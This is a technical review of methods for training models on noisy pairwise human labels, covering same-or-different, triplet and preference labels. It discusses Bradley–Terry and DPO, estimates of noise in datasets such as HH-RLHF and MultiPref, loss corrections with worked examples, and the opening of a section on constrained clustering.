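# Learning from Noisy Pairwise Human Labels: Robustness Methods and the Limits of Their Guarantees

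## What pairwise labels are, how they go wrong, and what a guarantee promises

Pairwise labels are human judgements about two items, or about two items relative to a third, that a machine-learning system learns from. Three kinds are common. A same-or-different label records whether two items belong to the same class, such as whether two photographs show the same breed of dog. A triplet label records which of two items is more similar to a third, such as which of two songs sounds more like another song. A preference label records which of two items is better, such as which of two answers to a question a reader would rather receive. Researchers use same-or-different labels to train classifiers and group images, and triplet labels to build maps of similarity. Preference labels are best known for their use in training language models, the systems behind chatbots.

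Some of these judgements are wrong, and the data don't show which ones. Many training methods try to handle these errors, usually by assuming something about how they arise. A good number of these methods help in experiments, but fewer have proofs. A proof covers only data that meet its assumptions, so a paper's theorem may not apply to the paper's own experiments.

Asking about pairs has practical advantages over asking for a class or a score. A person can see that two birds belong to one species without knowing its name. People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares scores and pairs for expert judgements of aesthetic quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores from 10 to 81 per cent. Pairs modestly improved annotators' rank correlation with the group consensus, which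 ranged from 0.714 to 0.870 with scores and from 0.777 to 0.923 with pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons were faster than direct ratings and more consistent between raters. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites controlled experiments in which comparing took less mental effort than rating. *Comparative Separation* (2026) traces the old idea of asking for comparisons to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. However, a bare choice between two answers gives less information than scores would, because it does not show whether both were good or both were terrible.

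### From comparisons to scores

Most work on preference labels rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a hidden score r, and a person chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r(A) − r(B) is the margin. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the margin is 1 and people choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so comparisons can determine the scores only up to an added constant.

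Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. It does this by lowering the average logistic loss, which for each label is −log σ(score of the chosen item − score of the rejected item). The table gives the loss for a label that agrees with the current scores and for one that contradicts them.

| Margin | Probability of choosing the higher-scoring item | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label contradicts |
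|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A label that contradicts the scores affects the fit most when the scores are far apart, so a few flipped labels on clear-cut pairs can do a lot of damage. Suppose every careful person prefers A to B, but one label in ten is reversed. The fitted margin then settles at log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, however large the true margin is.

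A reward model is a neural network trained on preference labels, usually with this loss, to score answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability of the answer under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference copy, and β is a positive constant. DPO uses these scores directly in the logistic loss, so it inherits the Bradley–Terry model and its sensitivity to reversed labels.

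### Slips, close calls and lasting disagreement

Two people may label the same pair differently for several reasons. One of them may have made a slip, such as a misreading or a misclick, and would correct it on a second look. The pair may be so close that even a careful person's label would vary from day to day. Or the two people may want different things and would still disagree however long they looked.

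*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a labeling mistake in Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF), a widely used public collection of preference labels. A user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other suggestions. The original annotator preferred an answer that kept discussing board games to one that proposed dancing, a hike or cooking together.

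Having the same person judge the same pair twice can reveal close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which 10 people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 58.6 per cent when they had first called one answer "slightly better" and 73.9 per cent when they had called it "much better". The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that even strong preferences are less settled than a single label implies.

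Lasting disagreement shows the opposite pattern, in which annotators repeat their own judgments but differ from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings never changed by more than one point. But agreement between annotators was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.606 for similarity of form and only 0.329 for similarity of meaning.

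Much of the disagreement in preference data appears to be of this kind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in two datasets and linked over 75 per cent of cases to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. One of their examples asks whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and an annotator could prefer either without making a mistake.

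Sometimes an annotator may have no preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer that people give only because they were asked for one. An annotator in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. The classification involves judgement, and the 44 cases are a selection of inconsistent ratings, so these proportions do not apply to the whole dataset.

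The causes call for different remedies. With more labels per pair, correct labels can outvote occasional slips. On a close call, the split in the votes indicates a small margin, and "correcting" the minority would destroy that information. When disagreement is lasting, a majority vote gives the larger group's preference. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by a similarly clear margin whether or not annotators had agreed, even when training used every individual label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* that structured disagreement works just like noise for an algorithm that seeks a single collective preference. That is reasonable if one consensus is the goal, but the "error rate" then depends partly on whose consensus the developer has chosen.

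### Noise models, from mild to harsh

A noise model is an assumption about how wrong labels arise and what they depend on. The models below are listed from mild to harsh, but the order is only rough because some of them overlap.

- One flip rate for all. Every label has the same probability ε of being the opposite of the correct one, independently of everything else. As long as ε is below one half, the majority of enough independent labels is right.
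- Rates that depend on the class. Annotators may miss a true match more often than they invent a false one, so "same" and "different" pairs have separate flip rates. For preference labels the distinction disappears, as *ROPO* (2024) points out, because swapping the positions of the two answers also swaps the correct label.
- A confusion matrix. This table gives the probability that an annotator takes an item of one class for an item of another. Suppose someone takes 20 per cent of huskies for malamutes and 10 per cent of malamutes for huskies, independently for each photograph. They will wrongly separate 32 per cent of husky pairs and 18 per cent of malamute pairs, and wrongly match 26 per cent of mixed pairs. Modest confusion about single items can thus become considerable error about pairs.
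- A rate for each annotator. Some people are careful and others hurry. A model can give each one a separate flip rate, or an annotator competence β_s that multiplies the margin: 1 is ideal, 0 means random answers, and −1 means that the person always leans the wrong way.
- Errors that depend on the items. Labels may go wrong more often on close calls, or on pairs where a large difference is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that choice data alone cannot in general tell these two situations apart.
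- Errors chosen by an adversary. Someone may reverse a limited share of the labels after seeing the data, picking those that do the most harm. *RE-PO*, a method for robust preference training, lists adversarial and low-effort feedback among the sources of noise in large datasets.

Confusion matrices come from a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed in the 1970s. Its central assumption is that, once the true class is fixed, annotators err independently of one another (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). With K classes, each annotator has a matrix of K × K probabilities, so the number of unknowns grows quickly. Majority voting also needs independence, and it treats all annotators as equally reliable. If most annotators share a misconception, say about which of two dog breeds has blue eyes, adding more annotators makes the wrong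 answer look more certain.

Errors can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Symmetric errors around a shared truth would not produce this gap, but the comparison cannot show which half was right.

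Papers on preference labels differ in what they count as noise. When two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27 per cent of choices will go to the lower-scoring answer even if no annotator makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues count every such choice as noise, because it contradicts the order of the true scores. Cao and colleagues treat this variation as part of the clean choice, and count as noise only an unreliable annotator's reversal of that choice. The same dataset can therefore have a noise rate of 27 per cent under the first definition and zero under the second. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model the two sources separately, with one noise model for random flips and another in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the margin.

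### Five things a theorem can guarantee

Theorems about noisy labels differ in their conclusions as much as in their assumptions. Five kinds of conclusion recur.

- Low error on clean labels: on new pairs with correct labels, the trained model rarely picks the wrong side.
- Identifiability: unlimited data of the given kind would single out the true answer, up to harmless changes such as adding a constant to every score. The related property of consistency means that a particular estimate approaches the truth as the data grow.
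- A rate at which parameter error shrinks. An error proportional to 1/√n, for example, halves when the number of labels n quadruples.
- Recovery of the wrong labels: the method finds which individual labels in the dataset are reversed.
- A bound on the trained policy's reward. The policy is the model's rule for producing answers, and the bound limits how far the average true score of those answers falls short of the best achievable.

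Im and Li prove a result of the first kind, low error on clean labels, for DPO and several related losses. Their bound on the error falls exponentially as the dimension of the model's internal representation grows. With enough data, the bound holds even when nearly half the labels are flipped. But the result covers only a narrow setting, in which prompts belong to two groups whose representations cluster around two directions, every prompt in a group has the same one-token preferred answer, and training stops early. Im and Li did find tight clusters in representations from the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, but they tested short statements about personality and behaviour, which are far simpler than the long answers that annotators usually compare.

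A model can have low error even when the margin and flip rate are not identifiable. If 60 per cent of the labels on a single pair favour A, the margin could be 0.41 with no flips, or 0.69 with a flip rate of 0.2. A is better in both cases, so a model that picks A makes no error on this pair, but these labels alone do not determine how much better A is. Labels on other pairs may help determine the margin if they have the same flip rate.

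Identifiability does not limit how much data is needed to find the answer. If the flip rate ε is the same for everyone and below one half, enough labels on a pair will always reveal the correct answer. But the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 0.49 that factor is 2,500, and few labeling budgets would cover such an increase.

Knowing the true scores and the flip rate exactly may not be enough to identify the wrong labels. If the flip rate is 0.2 and a label records the choice that 40 per cent of clean judgements would make, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the label was not flipped is (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.73. The label is more likely to be genuine than flipped, even though it contradicts the true scores. Cao and colleagues use the same calculation to weight labels during training. They also prove that their procedure converges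 to each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the language model's preference probabilities are already exactly right, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

A reward model can be right about most pairs and still lead a policy to give bad answers. Suppose it orders 99 of 100 possible answers perfectly but places the worst one on top. It is wrong on 99 of the 4,950 pairs, an error of 2 per cent, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer will give the worst one every time. Clean data also offer no protection if they don't cover the kinds of answers the policy gives. A developer could correct every reversed label in a set of short answers and still know little about the long answers that the trained model later produces.

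### How noisy preference data are

Papers on the subject often state that 20 to 40 per cent of preference pairs are noisy. Cao and colleagues repeat the figure and cite Gao and colleagues, who collected noise rates from earlier work. Only one of those entries is for human labels. It gives a rate of 19 to 37 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. The others are for AI judges and reward models.

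The human entry goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people voted on pairs of answers. Two people agreed 81 per cent of the time excluding ties and 63 per cent including them, so they disagreed 19 and 37 per cent of the time. Nobody had established which votes were correct. Gao and colleagues describe the voters as crowd workers whose labels contradicted a ground truth, but most were graduate students, and the contradictions were between their own votes.

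Estimating an error rate from a disagreement rate requires strong assumptions. If each comparison has one correct answer and two people each get it wrong independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 19 per cent then corresponds to an error rate of about 11 per cent. The real error rate could be lower, because some disagreements reflect differences in taste, or higher, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

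The difference matters for training. Gao and colleagues added artificial noise to preference labels and measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Below a noise rate of 30 per cent, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The often-quoted drop of 30 points therefore comes from very high noise rates.

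More recent measurements of disagreement vary widely, partly because of ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44 per cent of the time, but they named opposite winners only 10 per cent of the time. Agreement was near 80 per cent in *TaP* (2025), on 300 samples, and in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where annotators of legal answers followed a detailed scoring guide. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several annotators per pair. They left out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

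*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyses MultiPref, which has labels from two crowd workers and two screened experts for each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of them. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Both groups still produced the same ranking of the six language models, because many individual reversals cancelled out in the averages. Jha warns that this agreement is not very reassuring, and estimates that the same shifts would displace at least one model in a ranking of ten with probability 0.86. Training on individual labels does not involve this averaging.

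It is less clear how much of this disagreement comes from close calls. Jha found that experts and crowd workers disagreed about equally often whether the two models that wrote the answers were evenly matched or far apart. But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that, for votes without ties, agreement between people and GPT-4 rose from 70 to nearly 100 per cent as the gap between the models widened. Both analyses use the models' overall quality, which is a poor guide to how close two particular answers are.

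Counting label errors directly requires some other authority on the right answer. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The majority preferred the originally rejected answer in 25 per cent of cases and called both answers bad in another 25 per cent. Im and Li cite this work when they state that such datasets contain more than 25 per cent noise. But the relabellers also disagreed with one another, and when Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs with low agreement, they attributed only 2 per cent to plain mislabelling. Most of the rest came from subjective questions and from different criteria or thresholds. They did not publish a similar breakdown for the 25 per cent of labels that the majority overturned, so the share of plain mislabelling among those is unknown.

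Other studies use AI models to decide which labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 per cent in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, because they conflicted with a trained model's output. Training with DPO on the revised datasets instead of the originals raised the win rate over the starting model from 51.0 to 55.7 per cent on HH-RLHF and from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent on TL;DR. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but it doesn't show that 25 per cent of the original labels were wrong.

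*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a much smaller number. Its audit of the HH-RLHF test data flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and an AI arbitrator confirmed 191 of them as errors, or 2.2 per cent of all pairs. At least two of three arbitrators confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The 2.2 per cent excludes any errors among the unflagged pairs, so it is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the total error rate.

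Published estimates of the share of wrong labels in the HH-RLHF collection alone range from about 2 to 25 per cent, depending on who decides what counts as wrong. Same-or-different labels are easier to check because the true classes are often on record. In one collection of image pairs, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk got 23 per cent of the labels wrong.

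## Training a classifier on flipped same-or-different labels

Binary classification is the simplest use of same-or-different labels. Every item belongs to a positive or a negative class, and the model must learn to classify single items from labels on pairs alone. Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, suggest asking about pairs when the topic is religion or politics, because people may hesitate to state a belief but be willing to point to someone who shares it. They show how to train a classifier from such answers when all of them are correct.

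### Rewriting the risk in terms of pairs

A classifier gives each item a score, and a loss function turns the score into a penalty: loss(+) if the item is really positive and loss(−) if it is negative. The classification risk is the average penalty over all items. If π is the share of positive items, then

risk = πP + (1 − π)N,

where P is the average of loss(+) over the positive items and N is the average of loss(−) over the negative items. Without class labels, nobody can compute P or N directly.

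Pairs help because "same" pairs contain a different mix of classes from the collection as a whole. Suppose 70 per cent of items are positive and items are paired at random. Then 49 per cent of pairs contain two positive items and 9 per cent contain two negative ones, so positive items make up 84 per cent of the items in "same" pairs.

Bao and colleagues use this difference to recover the risk. Let U be the average of loss(+) over all items, and let S be its average over items in "same" pairs, multiplied by the share of pairs that are "same". If M is the average of loss(+) over negative items, then

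S = π²P + (1 − π)²M

U = πP + (1 − π)M.

Subtracting (1 − π)U from S cancels M and leaves π(2π − 1)P. Dividing by 2π − 1 gives πP, the first half of the risk. Similar steps with loss(−) give the second half.

Dividing by 2π − 1 multiplies sampling error by 2.5 at π = 0.7 and by 50 at π = 0.51. When π is exactly one half, "same" pairs contain the same mix of positives and negatives as the data overall, and the method fails. It fails because it averages over single items and ignores which items were paired. A model that predicts the label of each whole pair can still learn. If two items are positive with probabilities a and b, they match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which depends on a and b even when the classes are balanced.

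The method of Bao and colleagues needs "same" pairs and a set of unlabelled items. Shimada, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Classification from Pairwise Similarities/Dissimilarities and Unlabeled Data via Empirical Risk Minimization*, showed that "same" and "different" pairs together are enough. If a share π of items is positive, a positive item matches a random partner with probability π and a negative item with probability 1 − π. For a single item, "same" therefore works like a positive class label with a flip rate of 1 − π. Shimada and colleagues proved that the trained classifier's risk approaches the lowest achievable with the chosen type of model. The gap shrinks as 1/√n for n pairs, with a constant that grows as 1/|2π − 1|.

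Even unlimited correct pairs cannot show which class is positive, because swapping the names of the two classes leaves every same-or-different label unchanged. The same ambiguity appears when Shimada and colleagues estimate π from the share s of "same" pairs, using (2π − 1)² = 2s − 1. If s is 0.58, π could be 0.7 or 0.3. Bao and colleagues point out that knowing which class is larger resolves the ambiguity. In *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) instead identify the positive class by also asking which item in each pair is more likely to be positive, but they assume that both answers are correct.

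### Wrong pairs and wrong items

In *Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data*, Dan, Bao and Sugiyama (2020) extended this approach to wrong labels and considered two ways the errors could arise.

In pairing corruption, the annotator misjudges the pair, with flip rate ε_S for true "same" pairs and ε_D for true "different" pairs. In labeling corruption, the mistake is about the class of a single item, and positive and negative items can have different error rates. For example, respondents to a sensitive survey may lie about their own class, and a moderator then compares their answers accurately. In both models, the chance of an error depends only on the true classes, so an ambiguous photograph is no more likely to cause an error than a clear one of the same class.

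With two classes, errors about items translate neatly into errors about pairs. Suppose each item is misjudged independently with probability q. The pair label is wrong when exactly one of the two items is misjudged, because two mistakes cancel out. This gives a flip rate of

ε = 2q(1 − q).

When an annotator's error rate per item, q, is 0.1, the flip rate of the pair labels, ε, is 0.18. It rises to 0.32 at q = 0.2 and 0.42 at q = 0.3. The useful signal in a pair label is proportional to 1 − 2ε, which equals (1 − 2q)² with two classes. An annotator who labels 70 per cent of items correctly therefore gives pair labels with only 16 per cent of the signal of perfect ones. With more than two classes, a confusion matrix has to replace q.

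### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, it is possible to change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let y be the correct label and −y the opposite one. The aim is a corrected loss c whose average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. This must hold whichever label is correct, which gives two equations:

(1 − ε)·c(y) + ε·c(−y) = loss(y)

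ε·c(y) + (1 − ε)·c(−y) = loss(−y).

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in c(−y) cancel, and the factor in front of c(y) is (1 − ε)² − ε², or 1 − 2ε. The result is

c(y) = ((1 − ε)·loss(y) − ε·loss(−y)) / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) introduced this correction for ordinary class labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, and researchers have since applied it to DPO.

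For an example, take ε = 0.18 and a model that is fairly confident in the correct label, with a loss of 0.1 on that label and 2.3 on the opposite one. The corrected losses are

c(y) = (0.82 × 0.1 − 0.18 × 2.3) / 0.64 = −0.52

c(−y) = (0.82 × 2.3 − 0.18 × 0.1) / 0.64 = 2.92.

The recorded label is correct 82 per cent of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.82 × (−0.52) + 0.18 × 2.92, which is 0.1 after rounding. This is the loss that correct labels would have given, and the correction recovers it without identifying which labels are wrong.

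For clean pairs, setting ε = 1 − π in the same formula gives the loss that Shimada and colleagues use. When the pair labels are also noisy, Dan and colleagues correct for both effects at once. If "same" and "different" labels have equal flip rates, the denominator becomes (2π − 1)(1 − 2ε), which is 0.256 when π = 0.7 and ε = 0.18. These error bounds shrink like 1/√n, so matching the bound for clean class labels takes about 15 times as many labels. Flips account for a factor of 2.4, and the use of pairs accounts for the remaining factor of about 6.

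Dan and colleagues prove that minimizing the corrected loss gives a classifier whose risk on clean class labels approaches the best achievable with the chosen type of model. But the proof assumes that π and the flip rates are known, and the share of "same" labels is not enough to determine both. If that share is 55.1 per cent, π could be 0.70 with a flip rate of 0.18, or 0.66 with no flips.

Their other algorithm, weighted classification, keeps the loss function but changes how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose the positive class is the larger one. When the two flip rates are equal, an item's probability of getting a "same" label exceeds 0.5 exactly when its probability of being positive does. Flips weaken the evidence but don't move this threshold, so no weighting is necessary. When the rates differ, the threshold moves to (1 − ε_S + ε_D)/2. If annotators flip 10 per cent of "same"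 pairs and 20 per cent of "different" pairs, the classifier should predict "positive" only when the probability of a "same" label exceeds 0.55. For errors about pairs, this threshold does not depend on π.

Dan and colleagues tested both algorithms on small public datasets. They generated pairs from the true classes, flipped labels at chosen rates and trained a neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, on items with correct class labels. "Uncorrected" is the clean-pair method of Shimada and colleagues applied to the noisy labels.

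| Dataset and errors | Clean pairs | Uncorrected | Corrected loss | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 30% of pairs flipped | 83.0 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Adult, 10% of "same" and 20% of "different" flipped | 83.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| Spambase, 30% of items misjudged | 89.7 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 78.4 |
| Magic, 20% of items misjudged | 83.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The corrected loss helped most on Spambase, where a 30 per cent error rate on items produced a 42 per cent error rate on pairs. On Magic it did slightly worse than no correction. Weighting was much better on Adult when the flip rates were unequal. The results are averages over only three random splits of the data, so differences of about a point mean little.

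The artificial flips satisfy the noise models by construction, so this is a fair test of the theory. But Dan and colleagues chose the flip rates and weights by cross-validation, a search for the settings that work best on held-out noisy data. Their theorems assume the right values and do not cover that search.

### Losses that tolerate equal flip rates

When "same" and "different" labels are flipped at equal rates, a suitable loss can remove the need to estimate that rate. *RoLNiP* (Maheshwara and Manwani, 2023) uses losses for which loss(+) and loss(−) always add up to the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(yz)), where z is the score and y is +1 or −1. It equals one minus the probability that the logistic function assigns to class y, so the two losses add up to 1.

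Substituting K − loss(y) for loss(−y) shows why this helps. The average loss under flips becomes

(1 − ε)·loss(y) + ε·(K − loss(y)) = εK + (1 − 2ε)·loss(y).

Flipping labels scales down the clean risk and adds a constant, so as long as ε is below one half, the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. The same substitution turns π into a constant and a scale factor in the clean-pair loss, so if every pair has equal weight, it is enough to know which class is larger. The logistic loss does not have this property because its values for the two labels don't add up to a constant. They sum to 1.39 when the model is undecided and to 2.4 in the example above.

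The theorem applies to the exact minimum of the average loss over unlimited data. Losses with a constant sum are not convex, so training may stop somewhere else. The theorem also gives no rate at which the error falls as the number of pairs grows.

Maheshwara and Manwani compared their method with Dan and colleagues' corrected loss, which they gave the true flip rate. The CIFAR-10 task was to tell photographs of aeroplanes and cars apart. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

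| Dataset | Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sigmoid loss | 86.4 | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| Adult | Corrected squared loss | 87.0 | 82.2 | 65.6 |
| Breast Cancer | Sigmoid loss | 98.9 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Breast Cancer | Corrected squared loss | 98.7 | 98.0 | 80.2 |
| W8a | Sigmoid loss | 98.1 | 96.7 | 86.9 |
| W8a | Corrected squared loss | 93.7 | 90.6 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sigmoid loss | 92.2 | 91.1 | 84.7 |
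| CIFAR-10 | Corrected squared loss | 92.4 | 90.5 | 84.1 |

The sigmoid loss performed much better on three of these datasets at 40 per cent flips, but the two methods were almost level on CIFAR-10. The methods differ in both their loss function and their treatment of noise, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. On W8a the gap was already more than four points without any flips. The corrected loss did very badly on Adult, where always guessing the larger class would be right about 76 per cent of the time. Dan and colleagues reported 81.4 per cent for the same correction on Adult at 30 per cent flips, against 77.2 per cent in this replication, so training details clearly matter.

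When "same" and "different" pairs have different flip rates, the rates matter again. To estimate them, Maheshwara and Manwani assume that the data contain at least one pair that is certainly "same" and one that is certainly "different". For a pair that is certainly "same", the probability that its recorded label is "different" is the flip rate for "same" pairs, ε_S. Maheshwara and Manwani train a network to predict the noisy label from both items, find the held-out pair with the highest predicted probability of "same", and use one minus that probability as ε_S. The same procedure with "different" gives ε_D.

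In 20 tests on five datasets, all the estimates were within five percentage points of the true rates, which ranged from 10 to 30 per cent. On Adult, true rates of 30 and 25 per cent gave estimates of 26.4 and 25.5 per cent. However, the proof covers only exact probabilities, and a network's predictions can be overconfident. The estimates also depend on the assumption about certain pairs. If the clearest pair has only a 95 per cent chance of being "same", true rates of 20 and 10 per cent would give an estimate of 23.5 per cent for ε_S, even with perfect predictions.

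Maheshwara and Manwani then multiply the loss on pairs labelled "different" by a constant that depends on both rates. Their formula for it appears to be wrong. In the proof, they confuse the share of "different" pairs that annotators label "same" with the share of pairs labelled "same" that are really "different". Under the paper's noise model, the constant should be (1 − ε_S + ε_D)/(1 + ε_S − ε_D), which agrees with the weighting of Dan and colleagues. With π = 0.7 and flip rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the correct value is 1.22, but the published formula gives 1.50. With the higher value, the classifier would reject items whose probability of being positive is between 0.50 and 0.68. This matters little when nearly every item is clear-cut, which may be why the reported accuracies for unequal rates are still high.

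### When the corrected risk falls below zero

In the worked example, the corrected loss on a correct label was −0.52. Negative values are harmless with enough training labels, because the large positive values on flipped labels balance them. But a flexible model can memorize a finite training set and match every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

If a network gives every recorded label a probability of 0.999, its corrected training risk is about −1.9 under the logistic loss with a flip rate of 0.18. No real risk can be negative, and the network's actual risk on those pairs, measured with the correct labels, is about 1.2. Greater confidence would lower the training risk further while raising the actual risk. The correction is still unbiased for any classifier chosen in advance, but a trained classifier depends on the recorded labels.

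Overestimating the flip rate causes the same problem even with unlimited data. If the true rate is 0.18 and the correction uses 0.25, the average corrected loss is 1.14·loss(y) − 0.14·loss(−y). On a clear-cut pair, a model can lower this loss without limit by becoming more confident. Underestimating the rate is safer because it only leaves some noise uncorrected.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) described the overfitting problem for classifiers trained on positive and unlabelled items, where the risk formula also contains a subtraction, and proposed a risk estimate that cannot go negative. Later methods for pairs split the risk into parts that should each be at least zero, such as πP, and use clamping, which replaces any part's negative estimate with zero.

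Clamping makes the estimate biased. Suppose the true value of one part is 0.1, and two equally likely samples would give estimates of −0.1 and 0.3, which average to the true value. After clamping, the estimates are 0 and 0.3, and the average rises to 0.15. Taking the absolute value instead gives 0.1 and 0.3, and the average rises further, to 0.2. But the absolute value has a practical advantage, because training pushes a part back up once it falls below zero, whereas a clamped part no longer affects training.

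*Learning from Similarity-Confidence and Confidence-Difference* (Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) compared all three versions. The graded labels gave the probability that two items match and the difference between their probabilities of being positive. On the Letter dataset with 20 per cent positive items, accuracy was 74.6 per cent with the unbiased risk, 93.4 per cent with clamping and 95.1 per cent with the absolute value. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the figures were 70.6, 89.0 and 90.6 per cent. With balanced classes, all three versions gave identical results because the risk estimates were less likely to go negative. A computer generated the labels, so the experiments do not show whether people could provide them.

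Tate and colleagues also proved that the bias from either repair shrinks exponentially as the number of pairs grows, so the estimate is biased but consistent. The bias shrinks more slowly when the true value of each part is closer to zero, which makes the guarantee weakest for nearly perfect classifiers.

These repairs prevent one kind of overfitting but do not correct wrong labels. Tate and colleagues give a separate error bound for noisy graded labels, with a term proportional to the average size of the label errors. More data does not shrink this term if that average stays constant. The correction by Dan and colleagues does better in theory, because its error keeps shrinking with more data if the flip rate is constant and known.

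Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to build stability into the objective from the start in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*. They use known class shares and losses that have a constant sum. If 84 per cent of the items in "same" pairs are positive, a perfect classifier has an average sigmoid loss(+) of 0.16 on them. Training minimizes the distance from such targets, so the objective cannot go negative. The theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists. Flips would also change the targets. At π = 0.7 and ε = 0.18, only 80 per cent of the items in pairs labelled "same" are positive, so the flip rate has to be known here as well.

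Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Uncertain Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, study labels that are deliberately uncertain to protect privacy. Each record shows that an item shares a class with at least one of two others, but not which one. They use the absolute value to keep the risk from going negative, and report better accuracy than earlier similarity-based methods. However, their claim of an unbiased risk has a gap because it relies on a probability density that does not integrate to one (at π = 0.7, it integrates to 1.47). The method also assumes that every record is true, so it offers no guarantee against annotators' mistakes.

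## Clustering images with same-or-different labels from paid annotators

One or two flip rates can describe all the errors when there are two classes. With ten, annotators may often confuse dogs with wolves but never confuse either with aeroplanes, and nobody knows these rates in advance. Clustering divides items into groups without class labels. Constrained clustering also uses same-or-different labels for some pairs, and deep constrained clustering trains a neural network to do the grouping.

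Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2023), in *Deep Clustering with Incomplete Noisy Pairwise Annotations*, wrote that methods with guarantees for noisy labels had been "largely elusive" in deep constrained clustering. They proposed one, VolMaxDCC, with a theorem for annotators whose confusions are unknown, and tested it on image pairs labelled by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

### Hard rules, soft penalties and annotator models

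Early methods modified k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its items. COP-KMeans, from 2001, adds the labels as hard rules. A "same" label becomes a must-link, which forces two items into one cluster, and a "different" label becomes a cannot-link, which keeps them in separate clusters.

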